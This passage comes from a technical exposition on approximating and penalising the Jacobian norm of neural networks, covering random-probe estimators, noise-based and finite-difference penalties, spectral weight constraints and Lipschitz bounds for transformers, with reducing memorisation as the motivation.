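$$\lVert v^\top J\rVert^2=v^\top JJ^\top v=\sum_{i,k}v_iv_k\,(J_i\cdot J_k).$$

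The average of $v_iv_k$ is 0 when $i$ and $k$ differ and 1 when they are the same. Only the squared lengths of the rows survive, and they add up to the squared Frobenius norm:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v^\top J\rVert^2=\sum_i\lVert J_i\rVert^2=\lVert J\rVert_F^2 .$$

In the two-output example from the first section, the rows at (0, 0) are (2, 2) and (1, −1), so the squared length is $8v_1^2+2v_2^2$. A random vector, or probe, of (1, 0.5) gives 8.5, and one of (0.2, −1.5) gives 4.8. The average over all probes is 10, which equals the squared norm.

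This is a version of Hutchinson's estimator, a 1989 method for estimating the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It also works with a vector $u$ that has one random number per input, because the squared length of the Jacobian-vector product $Ju$ has the same average, $\lVert J\rVert_F^2$.

The gradient of the estimate with respect to the weights equals, on average, the gradient of the exact penalty. Drawing a new random direction at every training step therefore moves the weights in the right direction over many steps, even if each update is inaccurate.

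### Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida's algorithm

Hoffman and colleagues turned this identity into a training procedure for classifiers. For a network with $C$ classes, a step with one probe per example goes as follows:

1. Run the batch forward to compute the logits.
2. For each example, draw $C$ normally distributed random numbers and divide them by the length of the vector they form, so that the probe has length 1.
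3. Multiply each example's logits by its probe and add up the results over the whole batch.
4. Run a backward pass from this sum to the inputs, and keep the record of the pass. The pass gives a separate vector-Jacobian product for every example.
5. Square the length of each product, multiply by $C$ and average over the batch.
6. Multiply the average by λ/2, add it to the task loss and run a backward pass to the weights.

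Step 5 includes the factor $C$ because the squared entries of a vector of length 1 with $C$ entries average $1/C$. The paper's algorithm has this factor, but the formula for the estimate in the main text leaves it out. Code based on the formula would make the penalty 10 times too weak on MNIST and 1,000 times too weak on ImageNet.

Training with one probe took about 1.3 times as long as training without the penalty for a small network on MNIST, and about twice as long for ResNet-18, a larger convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The exact penalty would need 10 backward passes in step 4 for either dataset. On MNIST, with batches of 100 images, networks trained with one probe, three probes and the exact penalty had nearly the same test accuracy and the same Jacobian norm. Varga and colleagues had used the same estimate two years earlier but had not analysed its error.

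The saving is far larger in a language model. For the 32-layer model in the previous section, one backward pass replaces the 8.4 million needed for the last layer's exact Jacobian. The program still has to differentiate through that pass, which requires attention code that supports second derivatives.

### How noisy one probe is

A single estimate can be far from the true value. Suppose the entries of the probe are normally distributed, and measure the probe along the Jacobian's singular directions. The squared length is then $\sum_i\sigma_i^2z_i^2$, where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values and the $z_i$ are independent standard normal numbers. Each $z_i^2$ has a variance of 2, so

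$$\mathrm{Var}\,\lVert v^\top J\rVert^2=2\sum_i\sigma_i^4=2\,\lVert J^\top J\rVert_F^2 .$$

*A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Luo, Zhu and Pfister, 2019) derives the same variance for a penalty based on random perturbations.

If $r$ singular values equal $s$ and the rest are zero, the mean is $rs^2$ and the standard deviation is $s^2\sqrt{2r}$. The relative error, meaning the standard deviation divided by the mean, is $\sqrt{2/r}$:

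| Equal singular values | Relative error, one example | Relative error, average of 32 similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141% | 25% |
| 10 | 45% | 7.9% |
| 100 | 14% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 4.5% | 0.8% |

Unequal singular values make the estimate noisier. If one singular value is 10 and 999 others are 1, the relative error is 13.5%, about the same as for 110 equal singular values.

The estimate is therefore least reliable for a Jacobian with one dominant direction, which could easily occur where a network separates a mislabelled example from its close neighbours. These errors matter less in training because they average out over examples and steps, but measuring a single example's sensitivity to within 10% relative error takes 200 probes when one direction dominates.

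Giving every probe the same length, as Hoffman and colleagues do, removes part of the noise. From their variance formula, the squared relative error for $r$ equal singular values works out as

$$\frac{2\,(C-r)}{(C+2)\,r}.$$

With ten classes, the error is zero if all ten singular values are equal and 122% if only one is nonzero. With 1,000 classes and one nonzero singular value, the error is 141%, about the same as without normalising the random vector, because a random vector with that many entries has nearly the same length every time.

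Probes made of random signs, with each entry +1 or −1, do at least as well as Gaussian ones. Luo and colleagues' general variance formula covers them too. For sign probes it reduces to

$$\mathrm{Var}\,\lVert v^\top J\rVert^2=2\sum_{i\ne k}(J_i\cdot J_k)^2 .$$

With sign probes, only the overlaps between different rows contribute to the error. In the two-output example, the rows are perpendicular, so every sign probe gives exactly 10, whereas Gaussian probes have a relative error of 117%. On the input side, the columns (2, 1) and (2, −1) overlap, so the probe (1, 1) gives 16 and (1, −1) gives 4, a relative error of 60%. Sign probes have almost no advantage over Gaussian ones when the outputs all respond to the same change in the input. If ten logits have identical gradients, the error is 134% for sign probes and 141% for Gaussian ones.

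### Square roots and separate layers

Jukić and Šnajder average the squared lengths over several probes and then take the square root, because they penalise the norm rather than its square. The square root makes the estimate too low on average. In the example just given, the two sign probes on the input side give squared lengths of 16 and 4. Their mean is 10, so the norm is 3.16, but the estimates from single probes are 4 and 2, which average 3.

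For $r$ equal singular values and $p$ Gaussian probes, the estimated Frobenius norm is too low on average by a fraction of about $1/(4rp)$ when $rp$ is large. With one probe, the shortfall is 20% at $r=1$, 2.5% at $r=10$ and 0.025% at $r=1{,}000$. Because it depends on the shape of the Jacobian, a larger λ cannot correct it in every case. Concentrating the same Frobenius norm in a single direction can lower the expected penalty by up to 20%. More probes reduce the bias, and penalising the squared norm avoids it.

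Taking the square root also changes which examples the penalty affects most. The derivative of $\lVert J\rVert_F^2$ with respect to the Jacobian's entries grows in proportion to the norm, while the derivative of $\lVert J\rVert_F$ always has length 1. If one example has a norm of 10 and another a norm of 1, the squared penalty acts ten times as strongly on the first, while the unsquared penalty acts equally on both. The squared penalty is therefore better suited to cases where a few examples are unusually steep.

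Jukić and Šnajder also penalise every layer, which adds a further complication. Taking a root for each layer requires a separate estimate for each, and in reverse mode each estimate needs its own backward pass. For 32 layers, these passes take as much computation as 16.5 full backward passes per probe. They report that fine-tuning Llama 2 took 3.2 times as long when they applied the penalty to as many unlabelled texts as they trained on, although this figure includes a second penalty, on curvature.

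If the penalty adds up squared norms instead, one backward pass can cover all the layers. Give each layer's output $h_k$ its own independent probe $v_k$ and start the pass from $\sum_k v_k\cdot h_k$. The products between different layers average to zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Bigl\lVert\sum_k v_k^\top J_k\Bigr\rVert^2=\sum_k\lVert J_k\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $J_k$ is the Jacobian of layer $k$ with respect to the embedded input. The combined estimate is noisier than separate ones. Forward mode avoids the choice, because a single Jacobian-vector product gives $J_ku$ at every layer on the way up.

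### Replacing the derivative with a difference

A program can also estimate $Ju$ without computing any derivative. For a small step $h$ in the direction $u$, a Taylor expansion gives

$$f(x+hu)=f(x)+h\,Ju+\tfrac{h^2}{2}f''(u,u)+\dots,$$

where $f''(u,u)$ is the output's second derivative along $u$. Subtracting $f(x)$ and dividing by $h$ leaves $Ju$ plus an error roughly proportional to $h$. If the displacement $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every input, squaring and averaging gives

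$$\lVert J\rVert_F^2\approx\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x+\varepsilon)-f(x)\rVert^2 .$$

The penalty is now computed only from outputs, so an ordinary backward pass can differentiate it and fast attention code works unchanged. The same two forward passes also give the change in every hidden layer. This method uses less memory than double backpropagation and allows faster code, but it requires the same amount of arithmetic. The second input needs its own forward and backward pass, which adds three matrix multiplications per linear layer, for a total of six.

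Scarvelis and Solomon state this approximation as a theorem with a remainder of order σ². The quantity they are estimating is also of order σ², so the theorem, as stated, allows an error as large as the answer. Their proof supports a smaller remainder, of order σ³. For smooth functions, the symmetry of the noise reduces the remainder to order σ⁴, and dividing by σ² leaves an error of order σ².

The two-output example shows the effect of larger noise. The exact squared norm is 10 at (0, 0) and 2 at (π/4, π/4), where the first output is at the top of a sine wave:

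| Noise σ | Estimate at (0, 0) | Estimate at (π/4, π/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 9.84 | 2.12 |
| 0.5 | 7.06 | 4.02 |
| 1 | 3.96 | 5.09 |

These estimates are averages over all possible noise, so more samples would not bring them closer to the exact values. When σ = 1, the point with the smaller Jacobian gets the larger estimate because the noise reaches the steep sides of the wave.

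This error could help reduce memorisation, because noise can reach steep parts of the function that the exact penalty misses when the network is flat at every training point. But random noise reaches them inefficiently. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, noise with σ = 0.1 moves the image by about 5.5 in total, but only about 0.1 towards a particular neighbour. Most of the other directions lead to images unlike any real photograph.

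A finite step can also give ReLU biases a gradient that the exact penalty on the logits does not. For the earlier unit $f(x)=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x+b)$ at $x=1$ with $b=-1.9$, the exact squared slope is 36 and does not change with a small change in $b$. A step of −0.1 switches the unit off and gives an estimated squared slope of 9. This estimate depends on $b$, and gradient descent reduces it by lowering $b$. A step of +0.1 leaves the unit on and gives the bias no gradient, so the effect depends on steps that cross a switching point.

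### Rounding when the step is small

Very small steps can also be lost to rounding. Many language models train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about eight significant binary digits. The next number after 1 in this format is 1.0078, so 1.001 rounds to 1. If an embedding's entries are near 1, a step of 0.001 leaves them unchanged, and the estimated sensitivity is zero regardless of the network's actual sensitivity.

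Rounding the outputs can instead make the estimate too large. Between 8 and 16, bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart. Rounding two logits near 10 can change their difference by up to 0.0625, and dividing by a step of 0.01 turns that into an error of up to 6.25 in the slope. In 32-bit arithmetic, the error is about 0.0001. Rounding inside the network has the same effect, so the whole calculation has to run at the higher precision. A vector-Jacobian product doesn't subtract nearly equal outputs, so bfloat16 rounding affects it much less.

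Dropout causes a similar error if the two forward passes switch off different units. If that difference alone changes an output by 0.5 and the step is 0.01, it adds 2,500 to the estimated squared slope. Both passes should use the same dropout pattern unless the penalty is meant to cover dropout as well.

### Training on noisy inputs

The simplest way to use noise is to add it to the training inputs and leave the loss alone, which requires no extra passes. Christopher Bishop showed in 1995 that this is approximately equivalent to adding a penalty. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*, restate the argument. The first-order terms of the Taylor expansion average to zero, which leaves

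$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(x+\varepsilon)\approx\ell(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H_\ell(x),$$

where $H_\ell$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. The trace is the input loss curvature, the quantity that Garg and colleagues found to be high for mislabelled images. Training on noisy inputs therefore penalises this curvature directly.

For a network with a single output $F$ and a loss of $(F-y)^2$, the added term is

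$$\sigma^2\bigl(\lVert\nabla F\rVert^2+(F-y)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H_F\bigr).$$

The squared gradient is the Jacobian penalty. The other part can be negative, so when the output is too low, it lowers the loss for functions that curve sharply upwards. Rifai and colleagues warn that this could interfere with training. The second part vanishes once the network fits the example exactly.

Classifiers behave differently. In a ReLU network with a softmax and cross-entropy loss, the added term is

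$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_c p_c\,\lVert\nabla z_c-m\rVert^2,\qquad m=\sum_c p_c\nabla z_c ,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$ and $z_c$ its logit. In logistic regression the sum is $p(1-p)\lVert w\rVert^2$. For the training example in the section on choosing a derivative, it is 0.42 when $w$ has length 2, but only 0.0045 when $w$ has length 10 and the model is almost certain. Like the loss gradient, it nearly vanishes on examples that the network has fitted confidently, including those it has memorised.

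Keeping the labels can also reinforce labelling errors. If an image of a cat is mislabelled "dog", its noisy copies all carry the same label, so training pushes the network to give the wrong answer throughout the surrounding region. This could produce the flat regions of confident error that Gamba and colleagues found in wide networks.

On clean data, noise did about as well as an exact penalty. Rifai and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST and reported these test errors:

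| Training method | Test error |
|---|---|
| No regularisation | 1.82% |
| Weight decay | 1.66% |
| Noisy inputs | 1.33% |
| Exact Jacobian penalty | 1.31% |
| Noise and Jacobian penalty | 1.19% |

They also propose measuring the Jacobian at noisy inputs. To second order, this adds a penalty on the output's curvature and a term involving third derivatives. The aim is to keep the function flat beyond the immediate neighbourhood of each training point.

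### Comparing two noisy copies

Luo and colleagues leave the label out. They perturb the same image twice, with independent perturbations $\xi$ and $\xi'$, and penalise the squared difference between the two outputs. When the perturbations are small Gaussian noise,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x+\xi)-f(x+\xi')\rVert^2\approx\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J(\xi-\xi')\rVert^2=2\sigma^2\lVert J\rVert_F^2 .$$

The factor of 2 appears because the difference between two independent perturbations has twice the variance of one. Dividing by 2σ² gives an estimate of the squared Frobenius norm with the same sampling error as a single Gaussian probe.

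At any noise level, the expected squared difference between the outputs of two noisy copies is twice the total variance of the outputs. The expected squared difference between a noisy copy and the original is the total variance plus the square of any shift in the average output. At the top of the sine wave, for example, noise can only lower the first output, so its average falls. The two-copy penalty does not include that shift.

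Besides Gaussian noise, Luo and colleagues use dropout and random data augmentation, such as altered versions of the same photograph, as perturbations. Augmented images still resemble real ones, so the penalty measures sensitivity to realistic changes and avoids most of the meaningless directions that pixel noise covers. The penalty then no longer estimates the full Jacobian norm, so a network could have a very low penalty and still be highly sensitive to changes that the augmentation never makes.

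Each training step needs two forward passes and a backward pass through both. One of the two copies can also supply the task loss.

### Stepping along the input gradient

For a penalty on the input gradient, a random direction is a poor choice. The loss is a single number, so its Jacobian has only one row, and one Gaussian probe on the input side has a relative error of 141%. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, step along the gradient itself:

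$$\lVert\nabla_x\ell\rVert^2\approx\left(\frac{\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x)}{h}\right)^2,\qquad d=\frac{\nabla_x\ell}{\lVert\nabla_x\ell\rVert}.$$

An ordinary backward pass finds $d$, which the program then treats as a constant. A second forward pass computes the loss at $x+hd$, and a final backward pass differentiates the squared difference with respect to the weights. The estimate has no sampling noise because $d$ is the one direction in which the slope equals the length of the gradient.

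Treating $d$ as a constant is safe even though it depends on the weights, because a small rotation of $d$ away from the steepest direction has no first-order effect on the slope. For example, in the previous section's one-weight model, with $w=2$, $x=1$ and $y=1$, the exact penalty is 4 and its derivative is 12. Finlay and Oberman's step size of $h=0.01$ gives a penalty of 4.08 and a derivative of 12.20.

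They found finite differences about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks for MNIST and about 50% faster on networks for CIFAR-10. By the count in the previous section, finite differences take seven matrix multiplications per linear layer and double backpropagation takes six, so the speedup cannot come from doing less arithmetic. On ImageNet, training on four GPUs took 32.6 to 33.9 hours with the penalty and 20.3 hours without it, an increase of 61 to 67%, which is more than the 50% given in the paper's text. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised training time from 2.1 to about 5 hours, whereas standard adversarial training took 11 to 12 hours.

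The penalty made the networks more robust but less accurate. At the higher of two penalty strengths on CIFAR-10, the average change needed to fool the network rose from 0.12 to 0.81, but the error on unaltered test images rose from 4.4% to 20.3%.

Finlay and Oberman argue that the finite step improves robustness because it also penalises a loss that rises faster than its gradient predicts. But a step of 0.01 is short, and the penalty is still close to zero on fitted examples.

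### Noise-consistency fine-tuning

Two methods for fine-tuning language models penalise changes in the predicted probabilities when the embedded input moves. *SMART* (2019) looks for the worst displacement within a given radius ρ:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}D\bigl(p(x+\delta),\,p(x)\bigr).$$

For classification, $D$ is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty needs no labels, and *SMART* describes it as a measure of local Lipschitz continuity, where $D$ measures the change in output.

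The search for the worst displacement has to start from a random one, because $D$ and its gradient are both zero at the original input. Each search step needs an extra forward pass and an extra backward pass to the embedded input, and training with the final displacement needs another forward and backward pass.

*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) introduces R3F, which uses random noise from a normal or uniform distribution instead of searching for the worst displacement. The penalty therefore requires only one extra forward and backward pass. A variant called R4F also limits the Lipschitz constant of the final classification layer.

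For small Gaussian noise, expanding the divergence gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,D\bigl(p(x+\varepsilon),\,p(x)\bigr)\approx\sigma^2\sum_c p_c\,\lVert\nabla z_c-m\rVert^2 .$$

This is the same sum that appears when a ReLU classifier trains on noisy inputs. R3F therefore avoids reinforcing wrong labels, but its penalty also fades once the model is confident. An example that the model has memorised with near certainty adds almost nothing to the penalty unless the noise is large enough to change the prediction.

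*SMART* responds to the steepest direction, like a spectral norm, whereas R3F averages over all directions, like a Frobenius norm. The difference can be very large for a long input. If a text has 128 tokens, each represented by 1,024 numbers, and the prediction is sensitive in only one of the 131,072 directions, a random displacement produces on average 1/131,072 of the divergence caused by the worst displacement of the same length. If a memorised text depends on a few such directions, *SMART* is much more likely to find them, although a short search may miss them too.

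Aghajanyan and colleagues report that their random-noise methods needed less computation than adversarial fine-tuning and performed better on ordinary tasks. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) used R3F, one of these methods, as its baseline instead of *SMART* for that reason. Aghajanyan and colleagues designed R3F to stop fine-tuning from degrading a model's general-purpose representations, and its success at that is not evidence about memorisation.

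### Approximating the nuclear norm with noise

Scarvelis and Solomon use the noise estimate for their nuclear norm penalty, which splits the network into $f(x)=g(h(x))$ and penalises the two halves separately. They replace both Jacobians with differences:

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\lVert h(x+\varepsilon)-h(x)\rVert^2+\lVert g(h(x)+\varepsilon)-g(h(x))\rVert^2\Bigr].$$

Each half needs its own noise because the Jacobian of $g$ is taken with respect to the hidden features, not the original input. The penalty requires one extra evaluation each of $h$ and $g$, which together amount to one extra forward pass through the network.

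Tests of the approximation used problems with two or five inputs and a known solution. Training took about 45 minutes with the noise penalty and 2 hours with the nuclear norm computed directly. The noise penalty gave about the same accuracy, but slightly blurred a sharp edge in the solution. These tests used ten noise samples per step, while the image-denoising network used only one. Smooth activation functions were crucial for accurate solutions in these tests, so the results may not carry over to ReLU networks.

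They accept the remaining error and suggest better estimators for applications that need more accuracy.

### Comparison of the methods

The table gives the work added to an ordinary training step, with one random sample per example. A "full pass" means a forward pass and a backward pass to the weights.

| Method | Added work | What it estimates | What it misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random projection (Hoffman and colleagues) | One backward pass to the input, plus differentiating through it | Squared Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian | Noisy when few directions dominate; blind to steepness away from the training points |
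| Layerwise projection with roots (Jukić and Šnajder) | The same for every layer | Frobenius norm of each layer's Jacobian | Too low when few directions dominate |
| Training on noisy inputs (Bishop) | None | Input loss curvature | Fades on confident predictions; spreads wrong labels to nearby inputs |
| Two noisy copies (Luo and colleagues) | One full pass | Variance of the outputs; squared Frobenius norm if the noise is small and Gaussian | Sampling noise; rounding at small steps, higher-order terms at large ones |
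| Step along the gradient (Finlay and Oberman) | One backward pass to the input and one full pass | Squared input gradient of the loss | Close to zero on fitted examples; rounding at small steps |
| *SMART* | One forward and one backward pass per search step, then one full pass | Largest nearby change in the probabilities | Fades on confident predictions; the search may miss the worst direction |
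| R3F (Aghajanyan and colleagues) | One full pass | Average change in the probabilities under noise | Fades on confident predictions; dilutes a single steep direction |
| Noise on two halves (Scarvelis and Solomon) | One full pass, split between the halves | Upper bound on the nuclear norm | Tolerates a few steep directions; blurs sharp edges |

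## Penalising weights or weight gradients instead

A penalty can also act only on the weights, which determine the Jacobian at every input. Limiting the weights restricts the network's sensitivity between the training points as well as at them, whereas the usual Jacobian penalty acts only at the training points. It also needs no double backpropagation. But the size of the weights is a very rough guide to how sensitive the network is.

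### Multiplying the layers' norms

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, so it stretches a change in the input by at most the matrix's spectral norm, $\lVert W\rVert_2$. A ReLU unit never increases a distance. Stretching factors multiply from layer to layer, so a network of $K$ linear layers with ReLU units between them satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le\prod_{k=1}^{K}\lVert W_k\rVert_2 .$$

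The bound is exact only if each layer stretches most in the direction that the layer before it stretched most. Consider a network with two layers, $f(x)=W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)$, where

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix has a spectral norm of 10, so the bound is 100. But the second layer undoes the first layer's scaling, which leaves $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Rescaling the two hidden units would turn both matrices into the identity and cut the bound to 1 without changing the function.

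The gap is far wider in real networks. For ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels, *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* reports products between about 10⁶ and 10⁸, while the Jacobian's spectral norm, averaged over the training images, was about 10 to 70. The Lipschitz constant lies between the two figures. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2024) notes that such theoretical bounds appear to be much larger than the true constants.

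Even an exact limit on the Lipschitz constant would not by itself stop a classifier from memorising labels. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) note, following earlier work, that dividing every logit by $L$ changes a classifier's Lipschitz constant from $L$ to 1. The predicted classes stay the same, including every memorised wrong label. The limit can discourage memorisation only through the task loss, which rises as the network becomes less confident.

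### Ways to limit a weight matrix

Suppose a weight matrix has singular values 8, 6 and 1, and the largest value allowed is 4. The common methods change the matrix in different ways:

| Method | Singular values after one application |
|---|---|
| Weight decay of 1% | 7.92, 5.94, 0.99 |
| Spectral weight decay of 1% | 7.92, 6, 1 |
| Spectral normalisation | 4, 3, 0.5 |
| Spectral hammer | 4, 6, 1 |
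| Spectral cap | 4, 4, 1 |

Spectral normalisation enforces the limit on singular values by scaling down the whole weight matrix, including directions already well below the limit. Newhouse and colleagues introduced the hammer and the cap. The hammer resets only the largest singular value, so others can stay above the limit. The cap lowers every singular value above the limit and leaves the rest unchanged. A polynomial in the weight matrix approximates the cap without a slow singular value decomposition.

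The optimiser matters too. Muon, a recent optimiser, makes updates whose spectral norm is at most the learning rate η. If weight decay of strength λ removes a fraction λη of the weights at each step, the largest possible norm $w$ settles where

$$w=(1-\lambda\eta)\,w+\eta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\frac1\lambda .$$

Weight decay of 0.1 therefore keeps the spectral norm at or below 10. AdamW, the more common optimiser, does not guarantee this bound because it does not limit its updates in the same way.

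Newhouse and colleagues compared two small networks trained on CIFAR-10 that both reached about 45% accuracy on ordinary images. The product bound was 7,618.8 for the network trained with AdamW and weight decay, and 15.2 for the one trained with Muon and a spectral cap. The second network, with a bound about 500 times lower, withstood larger adversarial changes.

### Why ordinary attention has no global bound

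The product formula covers linear layers and simple activation functions, but transformers also contain attention, which replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the tokens' vectors. In the simplest case, each token is a single number and a learned weight $a$ scales the products between tokens:

$$f_i=\sum_j P_{ij}x_j,\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{e^{a x_ix_j}}{\sum_k e^{a x_ix_k}} .$$

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that this function has no finite Lipschitz constant. When $x_i=0$, all $N$ tokens get equal weight, and the derivative is

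$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}=a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N)+\frac1N .$$

With $a=1$ and three tokens with values 0, $c$ and $-c$, the derivative at the first token is 1 when $c=1$, 67 when $c=10$ and 6,667 when $c=100$. A small change in the first token shifts the weights towards $c$ or $-c$, and the further apart those values are, the more the average moves. Shrinking $a$ does not help, because increasing $c$ cancels the effect.

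*How Smooth Is Attention?* shows that a bound does exist if the inputs stay within a fixed range, but it depends on that range. Kim and colleagues propose computing the attention weights from the squared distances between tokens instead of their products. This version has a global bound if the same matrix produces both the queries and the keys, the two vectors that attention compares. That bound still grows with the number of tokens $N$, roughly as $\sqrt N\log N$.

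*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) instead makes both the attention and feed-forward blocks Lipschitz by construction. It proves that such networks can approximate any function in a Lipschitz-constrained class, but this does not guarantee that training will find a good network of practical size.

### Training a transformer under a fixed bound

Newhouse and colleagues changed the transformer itself to make a bound possible. An ordinary layer adds a block's output to its input, $x+\mathrm{block}(x)$, which can double the bound at every layer even if the block's own constant is 1. For a network with $N$ layers, they used a weighted average instead:

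$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,\mathrm{block}(x).$$

They also scaled down the attention scores, removed layer normalisation and limited the size of the embeddings. After every training step, they applied one of the weight constraints. They then trained models with 145 million parameters on web text:

| Largest norm allowed per weight matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Next-token accuracy | Validation loss |
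|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (standard model) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.28 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.05 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.57 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.28 |

A loss of 5.05 corresponds to choosing among about 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the standard model. Matching the standard model required four times as much training text and a bound too large to be meaningful.

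The true Lipschitz constant may be far lower than 10²⁶⁴. On one large batch, the largest activation in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard one. The constraints also stabilised training, since the modified transformer diverged without them. On a much smaller task, predicting Shakespeare's text, a model with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached a lower loss than a public baseline (1.29 against 1.47). However, the baseline used a different optimiser and may have been poorly tuned.

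These experiments measured accuracy and stability. A later section on language models covers a test of spectral regularisation on verbatim memorisation.

### From weight gradients to input gradients

Training already computes the weight gradient, which makes it a convenient thing to penalise, and it has a direct connection with the input gradient. Let a linear layer compute $u=Wx$, and let $g=\partial\ell/\partial u$ be the backward signal, the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Since $u_i=\sum_jW_{ij}x_j$, the chain rule gives $\partial\ell/\partial W_{ij}=g_ix_j$ and $\partial\ell/\partial x_j=\sum_iW_{ij}g_i$. In matrix form,

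$$\nabla_W\ell=g\,x^\top,\qquad \nabla_x\ell=W^\top g .$$

The weight gradient is the outer product of the backward signal and the layer's input, so its Frobenius norm is $\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert$. The input gradient is no longer than $\lVert W\rVert_2\lVert g\rVert$. Combining the two gives

$$\lVert\nabla_x\ell\rVert\le\frac{\lVert W\rVert_2}{\lVert x\rVert}\,\lVert\nabla_W\ell\rVert_F .$$

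For example, let $x=(3,4)$, $g=(0.6,0.8)$ and $W$ be diagonal with entries 3 and 1. The weight gradient has norm 5, so the norm of the input gradient is at most 3/5 × 5 = 3. Its actual norm is 1.97.

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, derived this kind of link between weight and input gradients for a network's first layer. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* extends it to later layers. The same argument works with a logit in place of the loss, so a small weight gradient for every logit would limit the logit Jacobian. In practice, people penalise the weight gradient of the loss, which is close to zero on fitted examples, as is the loss's input gradient.

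### Where the link breaks

The inequality holds in only one direction. If $W^\top g=0$, the input gradient is zero even if the weight gradient is large. A network with low input sensitivity can therefore still have large weight gradients.

The limit is also weak when the layer's weights are large or its input is small. In the network $f(x)=w_2w_1x$ at $x=1$, with $w_1=w_2=1$, the derivatives with respect to both weights are 1. Setting $w_1=10$ and $w_2=0.1$ leaves the function and its slope unchanged, but the derivative with respect to $w_1$ falls to 0.1 and the one with respect to $w_2$ rises to 10. As with layerwise Jacobian penalties, this change would lower a penalty on the first layer alone but raise a penalty on both layers.

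Transformers create a further problem because they apply the same weight matrix at every token. The weight gradient is therefore a sum over positions, $\sum_t g_tx_t^\top$. If a layer receives the same vector at two positions, with backward signals $g$ and $-g$, the two contributions to this sum cancel, but the gradient with respect to each token's vector can still be nonzero. Skip connections also carry the embedded input around each block, so part of the input gradient never passes through that block's weights.

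### Batch and per-sample penalties

The same cancellation happens between training examples. Suppose two examples have weight gradients of +3 and −3. Their average is 0, so a penalty on the squared batch gradient is 0. A per-sample penalty squares each gradient before averaging, so it is 9.

For $B$ examples drawn at random, the two penalties have a simple relationship. If μ is the average gradient over the whole training set and $M$ is the average squared norm of the individual gradients, the expected batch penalty is

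$$\mathbb{E}\,\Bigl\lVert\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}g_i\Bigr\rVert^2=\frac1B\,M+\Bigl(1-\frac1B\Bigr)\lVert\mu\rVert^2 ,$$

where $g_i$ is now the weight gradient of example $i$. If half the training set has a gradient of +3 and half −3, then $\mu=0$ and $M=9$. A batch of 32 gives an average penalty of 9/32, or about 0.28. Raising λ by a factor of 32 would restore the per-sample part, but it would also magnify the penalty on μ, the direction that helps the training set as a whole. Early in training, when μ is large, that could slow down learning of general patterns more than memorisation.

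An exact per-sample penalty is harder to compute for weight gradients than for input gradients. For a plain linear layer, though, the squared gradient norm for one example is $\lVert g\rVert^2\lVert x\rVert^2$, where $x$ is the layer's input and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, so it can be computed without forming a separate gradient matrix. In a transformer, the squared norm becomes a sum over pairs of tokens, $\sum_{s,t}(g_s\cdot g_t)(x_s\cdot x_t)$.

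### Gradient regularisation, implicit and explicit

Ordinary gradient descent already contains a mild penalty on the weight gradient. Each update moves in a straight line for a finite distance, whereas a continuous descent would keep adjusting its direction. Barrett and Dherin showed in 2021 that steps with learning rate η approximately follow a continuous descent on a different loss:

$$\tilde{\mathcal L}(w)=\mathcal L(w)+\frac{\eta}{4}\lVert\nabla\mathcal L(w)\rVert^2 .$$

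For the loss $\tfrac12w^2$ with η = 0.1, one gradient descent step from $w=1$ gives 0.9. Continuous descent for the same time gives 0.9048 on the original loss and 0.9003 on the modified loss. This effect, known as implicit gradient regularisation, grows with the learning rate. With random batches, the penalty applies to the batch gradient.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, connect this effect to input sensitivity. They define a network's geometric complexity as essentially the squared Frobenius norm of its Jacobian, averaged over the training examples. They argue that penalties on weight norm, spectral norm and flatness all keep it low, as does implicit gradient regularisation. That supports using these methods as substitutes for a Jacobian penalty, but an average over training examples does not measure sensitivity between them.

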